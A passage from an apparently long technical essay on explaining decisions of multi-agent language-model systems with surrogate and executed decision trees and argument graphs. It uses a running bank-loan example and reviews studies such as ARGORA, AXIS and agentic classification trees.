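            |-- no  --> approve
```

Suppose the second tree also matches 184 of the 200 outputs, so that fidelity gives no reason to prefer either tree. This could easily happen, since people who have been in a job longer often earn more. Each tree is wrong on 16 files, so the two could disagree on as many as 32 files or on none. Even if they never disagree on these files, they imply different advice. For an applicant with enough income, an unsigned page and a job she started six months ago, the first tree implies that she should sign the page, and the second that she should wait a year and a half.

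Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) took the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and ranked the features by importance to each model. Some features' rankings differed substantially between models.

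*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) presents the effect as an opportunity, because someone who can choose among equally accurate models can take the simplest or fairest. This works when the chosen model will make the decisions, as when a tree replaces the system, but not when the tree is meant to explain an existing system, because the simplest tree may use features that played no part in that system's decisions.

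For example, in the market simulator, Niu and colleagues trained some stand-ins for the language model agents on each agent's own earlier analyses and explanations, others on text from a different agent, and others on the same fixed text every time. When the stand-ins worked from their own earlier outputs over a full trading day, they reached 77.8%, 78.2% and 78.6% balanced accuracy, respectively, so fidelity on this test doesn't show whether an agent's earlier text influences its trades. In an easier test, where the stand-ins received the agents' recorded analyses, the agent's own text helped by 4 to 4.5 points.

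### Agreement on answers and on what drives them

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested directly whether models that give the same answers also respond to the same parts of the input. They compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families in pairs, with one model standing in for the other. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. The score L(x) says how strongly a model favours "yes" over "no". Its change when a sentence is missing is that sentence's attribution:

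```
attribution of sentence i = L(x) - L(x without sentence i)

prediction agreement  = r^2 between the two models' scores
attribution agreement = r^2 between the two models' attributions
```

The squared correlation, r^2, is 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's. The median r^2 over all pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions fell to 0.168. Repeated measurements of sentence attributions gave a ceiling of at least 0.913, so random variation is not the main reason the models' sentence attributions differ.

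Much of the models' agreement on predictions arises because most of them can tell a "yes" question from a "no" question, so it would be too simple to conclude that they agree about answers and disagree about reasons. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", median agreement was 0.498 on predictions and 0.428 on attributions. Among "no" questions, it was 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement was higher on attributions than on predictions, at 0.559 against 0.214 for "yes" and 0.508 against 0.197 for "no". High agreement on answers is therefore poor evidence about attributions, for much the same reason that refusing every applicant scores well on loans.

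A stand-in can be more reliable for some cases than for others. When Qwen 2.5-14B stood in for GPT-4o, one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer in a third of the questions. On those questions, Qwen picked the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. These stand-ins were all language models that read the full text. A surrogate tree uses only a few features, so there is even less reason to assume that it depends on the same things as the system it imitates.

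To help choose between its two trees, the bank can look for files on which they disagree, such as one from a well-paid applicant with signed documents and a new job. If the past files include none, the bank can write one and run it through the system, which is a simple causal test.

### Choosing features for written applications

So far the bank's files have come with ready-made features. Real applications may include letters, contracts and scanned payslips, and someone has to decide which features to extract from them before fitting a tree. The tree can use only those features. If the agents were reacting to spelling mistakes in the applicant's letter and nobody listed spelling as a feature, the tree will use a listed feature that correlates with spelling, perhaps the applicant's level of education, and could still have high fidelity.

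A language model can suggest the features and assign their values. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) does this for a language model that judges whether texts are harmful. One model proposes concepts, another labels the texts with them, and further steps check the results and condense them into a short set of rules. The rules imitated the judge better than the baseline did. Readers rated the explanations as significantly more useful, although they understood the judge only marginally better and struggled to make sense of the rules. The models that propose concepts and label texts can also introduce their own biases, so an error in the tree may come from a wrong label rather than a poor fit.

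In a multi-agent system, the features can also come from the agents' messages. If they include the three votes, the program will find the vote-counting tree again, which has a fidelity of 100% but explains nothing about the applicant. If the features are the agents' answers about income and documents, the tree shows how these answers lead to a decision but not where the answers came from. Only features of the application itself can connect the decision to something the applicant could change, but a tree built from them leaves out the agents' discussion.

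A compromise is to fit one tree to each agent and then apply the real decision rule to the trees' votes. This keeps the separate objections of B and C visible, but it is least accurate when the agents disagree. If each tree matches its agent on 92% of files and the trees err independently, the trees' majority matches the agents' majority about 98% of the time when the agents are unanimous, but only 86% when they split 2 to 1.

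## Trees that the system follows when it decides

A surrogate tree that matches 92% of the bank's decisions can still mispredict the decision on the next applicant. This can't happen with an executed tree, because the tree itself produces the decision. A program works through the tree's questions, follows the branch for each answer, and logs the path that led to the output.

This holds only if a program chooses the branches. If a language model instead reads the whole tree in its prompt and reports which path it took, the report is another trace, and the model may not have used that path.

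### Questions in plain language

Ordinary decision trees need a table of features. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) replaces the features with yes-or-no questions in plain language, such as whether a patient is coughing up blood. In its Agentic Classification Tree, a language model answers each question from the patient's own description, and a program uses the answers to move down the tree. The method uses a single model with no discussion, but a group of agents could answer the questions instead.

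The questions come from examples with known labels. A good question separates the labels, and the program measures how well it does so by Gini impurity:

```
Gini(D)  = 1 - (share of positives in D)^2 - (share of negatives in D)^2

impurity = (n_yes / n) Gini(D_yes) + (n_no / n) Gini(D_no)
```

Suppose a bank has ten old applications, five good and five bad, so their Gini impurity is 0.5. The question "Is every page signed?" splits them into a "yes" group with five good applications and one bad, and a "no" group with four bad. The "yes" group has an impurity of 0.28 and the "no" group 0, so the average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to 0.17.

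A standard algorithm tries every feature in the table. Nobody can list every possible English question, so the method rewrites one question again and again:

1. It starts with a generic question, whether the example belongs to "the positive class", which does not reveal the task.
2. A language model answers the question for every training example, and a program computes the impurity.
3. In each branch, a language model compares the examples whose label fits the answer with those whose label does not, and describes what separates them.
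4. A language model uses this description to criticise the question and rewrite it.
5. After 5 to 20 rewrites, the program keeps the question with the lowest impurity, splits the examples, and starts again in each branch.

In one run, the task was to tell tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis. The generic question had an impurity of 0.495. Asking about severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever reduced this to 0.470, and asking only about coughing up blood reduced it to 0.468. Because these gains are small, the tree needs several questions. Grari and colleagues limit the trees to four levels and each question to two uses of "and" or "or", so a typical path has one to three short questions.

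The next table shows accuracy averaged over four small models. The optimised prompt comes from the better of two methods that use training examples to improve a prompt automatically. The word-based tree is an ordinary decision tree that splits on individual words and phrases.

| Task | Step-by-step prompt | Optimised prompt | Question tree | Word-based tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 62.3% | 65.1% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
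| Spam | 89.4% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Attempts to bypass safety rules | 84.5% | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Bank customers who leave | 49.8% | 54.1% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| Film reviews | 94.1% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 66.8% |

The step-by-step prompt included no training examples, which partly explains its gap to the question tree. The two prompt-optimisation methods are a fairer comparison, and the tree beat them by averages of 4.7 and 5.1 points. This lead depends on picking the best tree size for each task. For example, on attempts to bypass safety rules, a smaller tree scored 86.4%, five points below the optimised prompt.

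For tuberculosis, splitting on words worked better than asking questions, and BERT, an older text model trained on the same examples, reached 90.3%. A readable path can therefore mean much lower accuracy. A better model reduces this loss. With the full version of GPT-4.1, a question tree reached 81.8%, while step-by-step prompting stayed at 62.2%.

### When one wrong answer settles the case

Experiments with images gave the opposite result. Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, had three models that can read images either name the class directly or answer the questions of a tree, one call per question. A language model wrote the trees and a person refined them. Direct classification won in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by between 3.9 and 65.1 points. These are the results for GPT-4o:

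| Images | Direct | Tree | Single questions answered correctly | Questions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 71.1% | 57.7% | 89.0% | 3.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 91.5% | 34.6% | 68.3% | 2.5 |
| Ten everyday classes | 87.9% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| Ninety everyday classes | 72.8% | 46.7% | 88.2% | 6.3 |

If each answer is right with probability p, all the answers on a path of k questions are right with probability p^k. For the everyday images, this gives 0.923^3.4 = 76% and 0.882^6.3 = 45%, very close to the tree's actual accuracy. The estimate is rough, because the accuracy on single questions comes from 20 images per dataset and the number of questions is an average over all three models. But it shows how a model that answers nine in ten questions correctly can get half the cases wrong.

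The models often had the knowledge that the tree required but made mistakes in reading the image. They answered the same questions better, by an average of 9 to 14 points, when they received the name of the class instead of the image. The tree had no way to return to an earlier question after a mistake. With added descriptions of the classes and the image, however, one model did better on traffic signs with the tree than without it. Mesabah and colleagues suggest keeping several branches open, as AgentAuditor does when its auditor is unsure. All three models they tested are well behind the current frontier.

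The two studies differ in whether several paths can lead to the same outcome, which matters for loans. In the image trees, each class has only one ending, so any wrong turn leads to the wrong class. In a tree with two outcomes, such as the loan tree, a wrong turn can still lead to the correct outcome. If a model misreads the income of an applicant who also left a page unsigned, the tree correctly refuses her, but for the wrong reason. The log accurately records that the income question decided her case, so she may look for a better-paid job without learning that she needs to sign a page.

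Having several agents vote on each question would reduce such errors. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time, and the chance of getting both questions right on a two-question path rises from 81% to 94.5%. Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Leaving the rules to a program

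Many of the loan questions don't need a language model once the documents have been read. For example, a model can extract the monthly income and the repayment, and a program can then compare the two amounts.

Medical guidelines allow the same division of labour. *CPGPrompt* (2026) describes a system that turns written guidelines into trees, which a language model then works through. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model does less. It reads the patient's record and fills in fixed fields, a program then follows the guideline, and the model writes a treatment plan from the options that remain.

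On a benchmark that asks for the guideline's conclusion, this system matched the reference answer in 96.3% of cases using Qwen3-8B. The same model applying the guideline by itself reached 83.2%, and two multi-agent systems built on it reached 77.2% and 78.6%. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the system beat the best alternative, a multi-agent system, by only 0.3 points, but it needed 2 model calls per case instead of about 21. Discussion between agents seems to be a poor way to apply written rules, at least with a small model.

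The facts can still be wrong. On lung cancer records, the system found the exact stage of the disease in only about 31% of cases, even though a program calculated the stage. Most of the errors probably arose when the model read the record, and every step after that could be inspected.

In *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025), a language model agent builds a decision tree from a table of data, testing splits and replacing branches in up to 20 rounds. The tree then makes decisions without the language model. The agent's tree beat a carefully tuned ordinary tree on 16 of 17 small datasets. On the one about credit risk, it ranked a random good borrower above a random bad one 71.7% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the ordinary tree and 79.2% for the best opaque models. Each node compares numbers, so no hidden judgement remains in the tree, but someone still has to turn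 letters and payslips into a table.

### Agents that play out the moves

*LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) describes a system that builds a game tree for decisions that depend on how another party will respond. The system identifies two players in the user's description and gives each one an agent with a role. The agents take turns proposing one to three possible moves until the game ends or reaches a set depth. A separate evaluator model then reads each complete path and gives it a payoff for each player, with a short reason.

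A program chooses the path by backward induction, working from the endings to the start:

```
value(ending)    = the pair of payoffs from the evaluator
value(decision)  = the value of the branch that gives the
                   player whose turn it is the highest payoff
```

Suppose the bank can refuse an application with a missing signature or ask for the signature, after which the applicant can sign or go to another bank. The invented payoffs run from 0 to 10, with the bank's first:

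```
Bank
|-- refuse now                      (3, 1)
|-- ask for the signature
    Applicant
    |-- sign                        (8, 6)
    |-- go to another bank          (2, 5)
```

The program begins with the applicant, who would sign because signing is worth 6 to her and going to another bank is worth 5. Asking for the signature is therefore worth 8 to the bank and refusing is worth 3, so the bank asks. This decision depends partly on the applicant's score for going to another bank, even though she doesn't go. If the evaluator had scored that option 7, she would leave, asking would be worth only 2 to the bank, and the bank would refuse.

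In this design, the agents propose moves and the evaluator's payoffs determine the choice between them, so an explanation of that choice should focus on the evaluator. The design suits negotiations better than a panel of loan agents, whose members assess the same applicant and have no opposing interests.

Pehlke and Jansen's main test concerns another part of their system, which lists the factors in a problem and estimates how they influence each other. They ran it 100 times on a logistics case about clothing shipped from Shanghai to the Nordic countries and compared the results with a study by human analysts. On average, the system found 55.5% of the analysts' 26 factors, and 62.9% of the 18 that concern transport itself. A factor counted as found if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with that of one of the system's factors, which is a lenient test. For matched factors,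 the system agreed with the analysts 57% of the time on which of four roles the factor plays, such as driving other factors or reacting to them, compared with 25% for random guesses. A language model rated both the system's analyses and the human study at 93 out of 100, but this score mainly rewards a well-formed analysis.

A companion paper, *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025), tests the game tree by running it 60 times on the Cuban Missile Crisis and comparing the chosen paths with a published account. The type of the first move matched in just over half of the runs, and the second matched in 29% of the three-move paths and 44% of the four-move paths. Of the 60 paths, 56 counted as de-escalation, but this is weak evidence for the method because the model had almost certainly read how the crisis ended, and its instructions favour ending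 the game as the depth limit approaches.

### What stays hidden at each node

Jansen and Pehlke call the line between the model and the procedure around it the "Explainability Barrier". Anyone can check the tree, the payoffs and the backward induction, which are above the barrier. The model that produced the payoffs is below it, and they concede that their approach cannot make the model's reasoning transparent. Pehlke and Jansen likewise write that they do not aim to do this. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that the answers in their question trees can be invented or inconsistent.

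Another of Jansen and Pehlke's tests shows how much a transparent procedure can leave unexplained. Agents representing different stakeholders scored 102 real investment proposals against weighted criteria, and a fixed formula turned the scores into a decision. Members of the online investment group that received the proposals had approved 70 of them. The procedure approved 97 with a small open model and 27 with GPT-5. It was equally transparent in both cases, but an applicant who understood it still would not have known why it approved so many fewer proposals with GPT-5.

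The loan tree has the same gap. Its log can show that B answered "no" to the question about the documents and that this answer was used in the decision, but not what caused B to give it. Still, the answer to a short question is easier to dispute than a verdict on the whole application, since the applicant can produce the signed page.

### Rules that have to earn trust

Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, let a tree gradually take over from a language model. Their simulated warehouse robot sometimes freezes in front of an obstacle that is missing from its map. Every two seconds, a supervisor reads a status report and chooses an action. Its options include letting the robot continue, making it wait, planning a new route and calling a human. If the tree has a trusted rule for the situation, it chooses the action. Otherwise, the language model GPT-6 Luna chooses,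 and its choice becomes a candidate rule.

A new rule normally uses three features of the report, such as how long the robot has been still and what blocks its route. If the model later gives a different answer in a situation that the rule covers, the program adds the first feature that differs between the two situations. A rule becomes trusted once the model has given the same answer in two separate runs.

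The program can also retire trusted rules. After each run, it replays the run with one action replaced by "continue". If the robot fails or arrives clearly later, the action was needed. If it arrives at about the same time, the action was unnecessary, and if it does better, the action was harmful. The program retires a rule after ten of its actions prove unnecessary or harmful, if at most one was needed.

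Over 200 training layouts, calls to the language model fell from 1.8 to 0.1 per run. Ceder and colleagues then tested the trees without the model on 20 new layouts where the robot always failed without help. Trees from three training runs handled 18, 19 and 18 layouts correctly. The language model, when called every time, handled 16, 15 and 18, and handwritten rules handled 18. The designers contributed considerably to the trees' results by choosing the features and setting most thresholds to match failure tests that were also in the model's prompt.

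One early rule made the robot wait whenever a pedestrian was ahead. The rule seemed to work because the pedestrian usually walked on and the robot made progress. Replays showed that the robot would usually have been fine without waiting, and the program retired the rule after six runs. In a separate experiment on repeated layouts, the language model sometimes taught a retired rule again.

The pedestrian rule explained exactly why the robot waited. Its features are measurements, so it did not depend on a language model's answer at the time. It was still a bad reason to wait, which became clear only in the replays. Across the 200 training layouts, only 41% of the method's recovery actions were necessary in the replays, compared with 67% for the handwritten rules.

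A bank could likewise use a tree for routine applications and its three agents for the rest. The bank would then have to state in each explanation whether the tree or the agents decided. Retiring bad rules would be harder, because the bank can rerun its agents but cannot find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid over the next five years.

### A different decision for the same applicant

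Suppose the bank replaces its vote on the outcome with the loan tree, and the three agents settle each question in the tree by majority. The applicant whom the old system refused now gets her loan, although no agent has changed an answer. This is the discursive dilemma again, and it means the bank has changed its lending decisions as well as how it explains them.

Three agents can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 ways. The old vote approves in 10 of them, and the tree approves in those 10 and six more. In those six, each question gets exactly two yes answers, from different pairs of agents. If each agent independently answers yes to each question 80% of the time, the old vote approves 70% of applicants and the tree 80%. If a policy requires only one of the two conditions, the tree approves fewer applicants than the old vote.

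These figures assume that the agents' answers stay the same, but they may change. An agent that reads one question at a time may judge the documents differently from one that writes a full assessment and debates it. In the image experiments, just adding the earlier answers to each prompt lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons.

The bank may well prefer the new decisions, since each one comes with a path that it can defend. Before switching, it should run both systems on old applications and examine the ones where they differ. But the new path can't explain an old refusal. If the applicant asks why the bank turned her down last month, the true answer is still that two of the three agents voted against her, even though the tree leads to "approve".

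## Influence between agents and explanations shaped as graphs

"Two of the three agents voted against her" describes the vote correctly, but it leaves open whether the two agents reached their views separately or one persuaded the other. Suppose another applicant's file leads to this exchange, in which the agents first answer alone and then read each other's messages:

| Agent | First message | Second message |
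|---|---|---|
| A | The income suffices and the documents are sound. Approve. | The bank already holds a signed copy of that page. Approve. |
| B | The income suffices and the documents are sound. Approve. | The income suffices, but C is right that a signature is missing. Refuse. |
| C | A signature is missing. Refuse. | A signature is missing. Refuse. |

The agents favoured approval by 2 to 1 before the discussion and refusal by 2 to 1 after it. A reasoning tree of the second messages looks like this:

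```
Application
|-- The bank holds a signed copy [A]
|   |-- approve [A]
|-- The income suffices [B]
|   |-- A signature is missing [B]
|       |-- refuse [B]
|-- A signature is missing [C]
    |-- refuse [C]
```

A graph, in which arrows can join any two messages, can show more:

```
B, first: the income suffices --------+
                                      +--> B, second: refuse
C, first: a signature is missing -----+
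       ^
       |  attack
       |
A, second: the bank holds a signed copy
```

The graph shows that B changed its mind after reading C's message, whereas in the tree B and C seem to have noticed the missing signature independently. B's second message combines one of B's own points with one of C's, and the tree can't show both sources because a node in a tree can have only one parent. A's remark about the signed copy is an attack on C's argument, but the tree gives it a separate branch, as though it were just another way of looking at the application.

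The order of the messages matters too. A and B wrote their second messages at the same time, so B voted to refuse before it could read A's reply. B might have switched back after another round.

The arrow from C to B is still only an inference. B attributes finding the missing signature to C's message, but it might have found it on a second reading anyway. To test this, the bank would have to run B again without C's message.

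### Support and attack in ARGORA

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, describe a system that arranges agents' arguments by support and attack, then uses a formula to choose an answer. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone, and each distinct answer becomes the root of its own graph.
2. Every agent agrees or disagrees with each answer and gives reasons, which become supports or attacks.
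3. The other agents support or attack those reasons.
4. The author of a reason can reply to the attacks on it.

A coordinating model gives each argument a base strength between 0 and 1, the average of its marks for relevance, evidence and logic. The model is told to treat 0.5 as a normal score and to expect most scores to fall between 0.3 and 0.7, because Jin and colleagues found that language models otherwise tend to give 0.8 or more.

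To avoid repetition, a program discards a new argument if its embedding is too similar to that of an argument one level up or of another reply to the same argument. This could also remove an argument that simply denies another, since a sentence and its negation often have very similar embeddings.

Each of these graphs is a tree with branches labeled as support or attack. It can show A's attack on C's argument, but not a single statement that supports or attacks two others. It also can't show B's change of mind, because the agents answer before the exchange and do not revise their answers in the single round used for the main experiments.

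The final strength s of an argument depends on its base strength w and on the final strengths of the arguments directly below it. The default formula, called DF-QuAD, is:

```
d = (product of 1 - s over the attackers)
    - (product of 1 - s over the supporters)

s = w + (1 - w) d    if d is 0 or more
  = w + w d          if d is negative
```

An empty product counts as 1, so an argument without replies keeps its base strength. Strong attackers make the first product small, which lowers d and weakens the argument, while strong supporters raise d and strengthen it.

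For the loan, suppose the graph for C's answer has four nodes with these invented base strengths:

```
Refuse the loan                                    w = 0.5
|-- support: A signature is missing                w = 0.6
|   |-- attack: The bank holds a signed copy       w = 0.7
|-- attack: The income suffices                    w = 0.4
```

The calculation starts at the bottom:

```
signed copy:  s = 0.7
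income:       s = 0.4
signature:    d = 0.3 - 1 = -0.7
              s = 0.6 - 0.6 x 0.7 = 0.18
refuse:       d = (1 - 0.4) - (1 - 0.18) = -0.22
              s = 0.5 - 0.5 x 0.22 = 0.39
```

The system approves the loan if "approve" reaches a strength of 0.50 in its own graph, even though a majority vote on the second messages would have refused it. ARGORA doesn't count votes, so an answer that A and B give in the same words enters the comparison only once.

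### Removing an argument

To find out whether an argument was needed, a program deletes the link between it and its parent, then recomputes the strengths. Everything below the deleted link goes too. In the example, "approve" stays at 0.50 throughout:

| Removed from the graph | Strength of "refuse" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 | approve |
| The bank holds a signed copy | 0.60 | refuse |
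| The income suffices | 0.59 | refuse |
| A signature is missing, with A's reply | 0.30 | approve |

The approval therefore needed both A's reply about the signed copy and the point about income. Showing this is more informative than listing the agents' reasons, because it separates arguments that changed the result from ones that an agent only mentioned.

The test can miss arguments that matter only in combination. If another agent had also answered C's objection, with a reply as strong as A's, removing either reply alone would leave "refuse" at 0.39 and the loan approved, but removing both would lead to a refusal. Jin and colleagues reasonably treat a decision as robust if no single deletion can reverse it, but that doesn't mean the arguments had no effect.

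Deleting a point also removes it from only one graph. The point about income probably appears in the graph for "approve" as well, as a support, and it stays there when it is deleted from the graph for "refuse". The result is therefore not what would have happened if nobody had mentioned her income.

### Whether the graph or the agents decided

In ARGORA, a formula selects the answer, so removing an argument and recomputing shows exactly how that argument affected the selection. Jin and colleagues limit their causal claim to this mechanism, which does not include how the agents produced the answers and arguments or how the coordinating model produced the base strengths. Deleting C's objection from the graph does not show what the agents would have written if C had never raised it, since they might have found another problem with the file.

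If a system decides by vote, the same graph would be only a model of the discussion. Removing a node could change the strength of "refuse" in the graph, but it would not change the agents' votes.

The coordinating model can also act as a judge and overrule the graph. It reads the answers and a shortened transcript, but not the strengths, and rates its confidence in each answer. If its top answer differs from the graph's, and its confidence in that answer is at least as high as the confidence the graph assigns to its own winner, a program looks for a single argument whose deletion would make the judge's answer win. The program deletes the argument if this brings the strengths closer to the judge's ratings without changing the graph too much. An explanation of such a decision has to mention the judge, because the program removed an argument to make the judge's answer win. With the default formula,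 this step never changed accuracy on any benchmark by more than one percentage point.

In the main experiments, the agents gave different answers on 635 of 2,454 questions. On the other 1,819, every agent gave the same answer before the discussion began. That agreement explains the choice, and no deletion from the graph could have changed the output.

### What ARGORA's results support

Jin and colleagues ran three agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. The vote in the next table is over three answers from the same model with a similar prompt. The ARGORA scores use the default formula without the judge. The last two columns compare the answer with the highest base strength to the one with the highest final strength, which shows what the supports and attacks changed. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

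| Benchmark | Vote | ARGORA | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 63.8% | 20 | 11 |
| MedQA | 81.2% | 81.2% | 14 | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | 82.4% | 88.2% | 8 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.9% | 45.0% | 12 | 10 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 63.2% | 66.4% | 14 | 7 |
| MuSR, object placement | 51.1% | 52.3% | 7 | 11 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 53.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 8 |

In total, the supports and attacks corrected 84 wrong answers and made 56 correct answers wrong. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, although MedQA is the only benchmark where it is statistically significant on its own. The net gain of 28 questions is about 1.1 percentage points, roughly half of ARGORA's lead over the vote. The rest must come from earlier steps, such as giving the agents different roles or scoring their answers.

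The vote is also a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. Three answers from the same prompt will then be nearly identical, so a vote can correct little. A vote over the first answers of ARGORA's own agents would have been a better comparison.

With five agents on the stronger GPT-5-mini, ARGORA beat the better of two voting baselines on three of five benchmarks, but trailed it by 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on team allocation. On that last benchmark, though, the supports and attacks corrected 17 answers and turned only 3 correct answers wrong. Jin and colleagues suggest that argument helps only when the model is good enough to keep track of the problem.

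They also gave ARGORA an invented report of a ransomware attack with four planted inconsistencies, such as a web address that contained the victim's name. Three agents on a 14-billion-parameter model found all four and called the report fabricated. The same model alone, and two larger ones, called it real. It is encouraging that the agents found details a single model missed, but this was only one report. Without genuine reports for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the group was better at spotting fabrications or just more likely to call any report fabricated.

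None of these experiments tested whether the graphs help people understand a decision. Jin and colleagues leave that to later work.

### Running the agents again

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a method that explains the behaviour of simulated vehicles by changing the situation and letting the vehicles react. A planning algorithm controls the vehicles, and a language model only investigates them and writes the explanation.

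If someone asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane, the language model can have the simulator remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle act differently from a given moment, or report what a vehicle was doing. The simulator runs the scene with the change, and the language model reads the result and drafts an explanation. It can repeat this up to ten times before writing the final version. In this example, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when vehicle 1 was absent, and had to slow down when it was forced to stay in its lane while vehicle 1 merged in front. This is good evidence that vehicle 0 changed lanes because of vehicle 1.

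In the loan example, the equivalent would be to delete C's first message and have A and B write their second messages again. A would have no reason to mention the signed copy, and B might keep its vote to approve. This would change what the agents write, unlike a deletion in ARGORA's graph. Because the agents' answers are partly random, the bank would need to compare many runs with and without the message. Gyevnár and colleagues did not test AXIS on language model agents.

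The evaluation compared AXIS with the same language models explaining the scene without a simulator, over ten traffic scenarios. Claude 3.5 did all the scoring. It rated each explanation against an expert's on a scale from 1 to 5, then used the explanation to predict a vehicle's goal and next action from four options. The scores below are given first without AXIS, then with it.

| Model writing the explanation | Correctness | Goal predicted | Action predicted |
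|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction rose for four, but action prediction rose for two and fell for three. With no explanation, Claude predicted the goal 56% of the time and the action 53% of the time, so several explanations did not help with prediction. Ratings of how complete, satisfying, trustworthy and detailed the explanations seemed also fell for three models.

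The reported gains in correctness are probably too high. For AXIS, Gyevnár and colleagues used the draft that scored best on correctness and these ratings combined, while the comparison model had only one attempt. However, they report that earlier drafts could also beat the comparison model. The percentages for each model appear to be based on just 22 questions, so a difference of 14 percentage points amounts to three answers.

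Running the right experiment doesn't guarantee that the language model will use the result well. After several rounds, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier questions and based its explanation only on that last result.

### Whether discussion matters to the output

If discussion had no effect on the output, there would be little point in drawing arrows between agents. The martingale model of Choi and colleagues gives discussion no expected effect on correctness, but only under certain conditions. If an agent has a total weight of S, leans towards the correct answer with probability p, and reads n answers (one unit of weight each, its own included) from agents whose average leaning is q, then:

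```
expected leaning after the round = (S p + n q) / (S + n)
```

When q equals p, the expected leaning stays at p if all agents start with the same weights and read every answer. It can move away from p when each agent reads only its neighbours' answers, or when the agents start with different views.

Agents with different views can influence each other in the model. Suppose A and B each lean 20% towards refusal and C leans 90%, each with a total weight of 5, and every agent reads all three answers. After one round, B's expected leaning towards refusal is 29% and C's is 72.5%, while the group's average stays at 43%. Discussion is expected to bring the agents closer together without making the group more or less favourable to the applicant.

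Discussion can have a large effect on a single case even when its expected effect is zero. Suppose three identical agents have weights of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If all three first answers happen to be correct, each agent's chance rises to 75%, and a majority vote will be right 84% of the time. If all three are wrong, each agent's chance falls to 37.5%, and the vote will be right only 32% of the time. Averaged over all possible first answers, the vote is right 64.2% of the time after discussion and 64.8% without it. Discussion can therefore be the reason a particular applicant was refused, even though it doesn't improve average accuracy here.

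The model fits real agents fairly well on most of the benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tested, where the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed over five rounds. But on formal logic questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, and on arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B agents improved from 63.4% to 69.8% after one round of discussion. When agents had different roles, debate also beat voting on medical questions by up to about two points.

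Some of the earlier evidence for debate may be due to how programs extracted the agents' answers. With an older method of extracting answers from free text, debate beat voting on GSM8K by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues had the agents write their final answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

I find the case against large accuracy gains from debate convincing for groups of similar agents that write at the same time, the setting Choi and colleagues mainly studied. The model is less convincing as a description of persuasion because it ignores what the agents argue. In the loan exchange, C's answer would move B towards refusal exactly as much as A's moves it towards approval, whatever either of them wrote about the signature. ARGORA's corrections suggest that arguments contain some information that a count of the answers misses, though the effect was small.

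### When a tree is enough

If the agents answer independently and then vote, a tree leaves out no influence between them, because no agent has read another's message. A tree is also enough when a program asks fixed questions and follows the branches. After a discussion, the bank can compare each agent's first and last answers. If no answer has changed, a tree of the final messages is usually enough, although agents may still have copied each other's reasons.

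If an answer has changed, the explanation should mention it, but this rarely requires the full graph. With seven agents and four rounds of discussion in which everyone reads everything, there are 196 possible arrows between messages. A graph of that size would be useful to an auditor but unreadable for most applicants. A better explanation keeps the tree and adds only the changes of answer and the attacks relevant to them.

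This applicant could be told that B first voted to approve, then changed its vote after reading C's remark about the missing signature. She could also be told that A replied that the bank already holds a signed copy, but B had not seen that reply when it cast its final vote. She would then know to ask the bank to check for the signed copy and run the discussion again.

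## What makes a tree faithful to the computation

If we tell the applicant that C's remark changed B's vote, we are making a causal claim that the agents' messages alone can't establish. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what in the system's computation caused the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge mistakes it for a model's actual reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

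*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ties faithfulness to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. The definition there covers scores that credit parts of an input, but it carries over to trees:

```
for every intervention in the set:
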